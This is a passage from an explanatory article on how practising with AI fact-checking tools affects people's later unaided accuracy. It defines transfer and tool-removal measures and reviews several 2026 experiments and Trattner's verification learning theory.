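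- **Active practice:** the person checks similar claims without AI but with the same other resources.
- **No additional practice:** the person spends the same amount of time on something unrelated.

A week or two later, everyone judges new claims without AI. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) is the difference in this later accuracy between people who practised with the tool and people who did something else:

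ETE(c, k) = E[Y_later(c) − Y_later(k)]

Here c is practice with the tool and k is the comparison activity. Y is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average over people and claims.

The second measure, Tool-Removal Cost (TRC), concerns the moment just after practice. Researchers give people new claims and decide at random whether the tool is available for each one:

TRC(c) = E[Y_now(c, with tool) − Y_now(c, without tool)]

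The name is a little misleading, as Trattner recognises. A high TRC means that the tool is useful at that moment, not that people have become dependent on it or lost any skill, since they may have been no better before they used it.

Rani and colleagues' figures don't give either quantity, because the 21.3-point gain is between a first and second look at the same items, and the 15.3-point fall is from the same people's performance a month earlier.

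### A tool that helps now and costs something later

Suppose that people have practised with an answer-first tool. Straight afterwards, they are right on 86 per cent of new claims with the tool and 68 per cent without it, so the TRC is 18 points. A week later, nobody has AI:

| Kind of practice | Accuracy a week later | ETE of answer-first AI against this group |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-first AI | 66% | |
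| Evidence-first AI | 70% | −4 points |
| Active practice | 74% | −8 points |
| No additional practice | 62% | +4 points |

In this invented example, people learned something from the tool, but less than they would have learned by checking the claims themselves. A developer could truthfully report the gain and a critic the eight-point shortfall, so researchers have to state which comparison they made. Neither result shows that anyone became worse at judging claims than they were at the start.

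Whether the eight points matter depends on how often people will have the tool. If they have it for a share s of their claims, their overall accuracy is 86s + 66(1 − s) per cent. Someone who practised without AI and never uses it stays at 74 per cent. The tool's users therefore do better overall if they have it for more than 40 per cent of their claims. Practising without AI first and using the tool afterwards might be better than either.

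### Experiments with comparison groups

Two experiments from the National University of Singapore come closer to this design, though each tested only a single session with the tool. The first, *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned people to three groups. One group read a summary with a verdict and sources, another explored the evidence with a chatbot that asked for their opinion at each step, and the third read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited a fourth group, who checked the claims with whatever websites and tools they normally used.

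| | Accuracy straight afterwards | Accuracy on new claims ten days later, without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Summary with verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |

Relative to the group that read unrelated news, the ETE was −0.6 points for the summary and −2.7 points for guided exploration, each with a margin of error of about eight points. One session with the tool therefore had no detectable effect on later skill. People also retained little about the specific claims. On claims repeated from the first session, the summary group's accuracy fell from 85.2 to 57.5 per cent, though the group that read unrelated news did worse, at 49.3 per cent.

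Compared with people's own search, the ETE was −16.3 and −18.4 points, but these figures may overstate the penalty for using AI. Churina and colleagues did not assign people to the search group at random, and only 45.8 per cent of its members returned, compared with 67 to 75 per cent in the other groups. When they removed the search group's top scorers to allow for this, its lead shrank to between four and five points and could have been chance. Some members may also have searched again, since those who returned scored 77.1 per cent in the later session, almost the same as the 75.8 per cent they had scored with a search in the first.

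Rani and colleagues found that people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions were somewhat better at spotting fakes afterwards, but this was one of many correlations they examined. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026), the second experiment, tested whether guiding questions help, using a chatbot that took people through five steps of questions before giving a verdict. Participants in the United States, India and Singapore used it on genuine photographs with misleading captions. Immediately afterwards, they judged such items slightly more accurately than a group that had seen unrelated news, by about 0.07 on a five-point scale.

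A week later, that advantage had disappeared among the 2,142 people the researchers could follow up. Jaidka and colleagues argue that the chatbot's users declined, unlike people who read links or a written explanation. The estimated decline was 0.10 points relative to the control group (p = 0.09), roughly enough to cancel the original gain. This is fair evidence that the questions taught people nothing lasting, but only weak evidence that they did harm.

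When Rani and colleagues measured the decline, people had used the chatbot earlier in the same session. Both papers cite the result as a decline "four weeks later", which could suggest that people had been without the chatbot for a month.

### Trattner's own data

Trattner illustrates the framework with a study of health claims. In the study, 552 adults in the United States practised with answer-first AI, evidence-first AI or sources alone. After a median of eight days, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new claims with evidence but no AI.

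Just after practice, both AI groups had judged four claims with the tool and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 69.2 per cent in the answer-first group and from 92.1 to 64.3 per cent in the evidence-first group. These drops of 19 and 28 points do not isolate the effect of the tool, so they cannot be taken as values of TRC. The help always came first, and people may have been tired by the second half or still influenced by the first.

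On the later test, the odds of a correct answer were 21 per cent lower in the evidence-first AI group than in the answer-first AI group, with an interval from 38 per cent lower to almost exactly equal. If the answer-first group was right 70 per cent of the time, the evidence-first group would be right about 65 per cent of the time. This direction is surprising, since one might expect people to learn more by judging first. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is too imprecise to show that the two kinds of practice work equally well. The study also had no group without additional practice, and everyone judged the same set of claims at each stage, so a change in scores between stages could reflect harder claims. As Trattner says, the study cannot establish whether anyone gained or lost skill.

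### Evidence from other tasks

Trattner cites other studies, which had mixed results. In an experiment with high-school mathematics, students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse without it than students who had never had one, but a version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. At several colonoscopy centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other things may have changed in that period, so the comparison cannot show that AI caused the drop.

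*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a reading experiment with a randomly assigned control group. After the researchers removed the AI, people who had used it solved 76 per cent of the remaining problems and skipped more of them than the control group, which solved 89 per cent. Part of the difference may therefore come from unwillingness to make an effort just after having help, rather than from a lost ability to read critically.

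In one decision-making task, people did better with AI and no worse after it was removed, though they had not learned anything measurable from it. In an experiment on recommending exercise, people made better decisions on their own after seeing explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with a likely mistake than after seeing one-sided explanations. None of these tasks involved checking claims, and most of the tests came soon after the help ended.

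### Why a more accurate tool might teach less

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, suggests that people learn to judge claims mainly by checking the evidence themselves, and that they check less when they think the tool is reliable. The theory describes how that impression forms:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) / (κ + verdicts seen)

The number κ is the weight a person gives to what they were told about the tool, measured in verdicts. Someone with κ = 10 who was told that a tool is right 90 per cent of the time would, after seeing 20 correct verdicts, put its reliability at (9 + 20) / 30, or 97 per cent. If only 16 of the 20 had been right, they would put it at 83 per cent and have more reason to look at the evidence. A tool with a higher benchmark score could therefore give its users less reason to look at the evidence, and leave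 them less accurate once they no longer have it.

Trattner has tested this only in simulations so far. The theory also assumes that a correct explanation from another source follows every claim, which rarely happens in ordinary use.

One possible remedy does not require a worse tool. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, and the only trial tested it on trained athletes. If the tool gives the correct verdict, "not enough evidence", a user can copy it without reading about the trial. If the tool instead prompts the user to say which change to the trial would alter the verdict, the user has to notice that the participants were not people who rarely exercise.

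### Who needs the skill

Trattner argues that people's skill without a tool matters most when they use the tool repeatedly, can learn the methods involved, are likely to face similar claims without help, and could do real damage by getting them wrong. Students and trainee journalists fit that description. So do professional fact-checkers, who may lose a tool at short notice, as the Arab organisations did when Full Fact's funding ended. Skill matters much less for someone who occasionally looks up a rumour out of curiosity, because the tool can be useful to them even if they never learn to check claims themselves.

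Paid raters may need to judge claims well unaided even if they never lose the tool, because their job is to catch mistakes it misses. Ordinary readers may always have a chatbot, but they will only ask it about a claim if something makes them suspicious, and someone who has become worse at noticing fakes may not think to ask.
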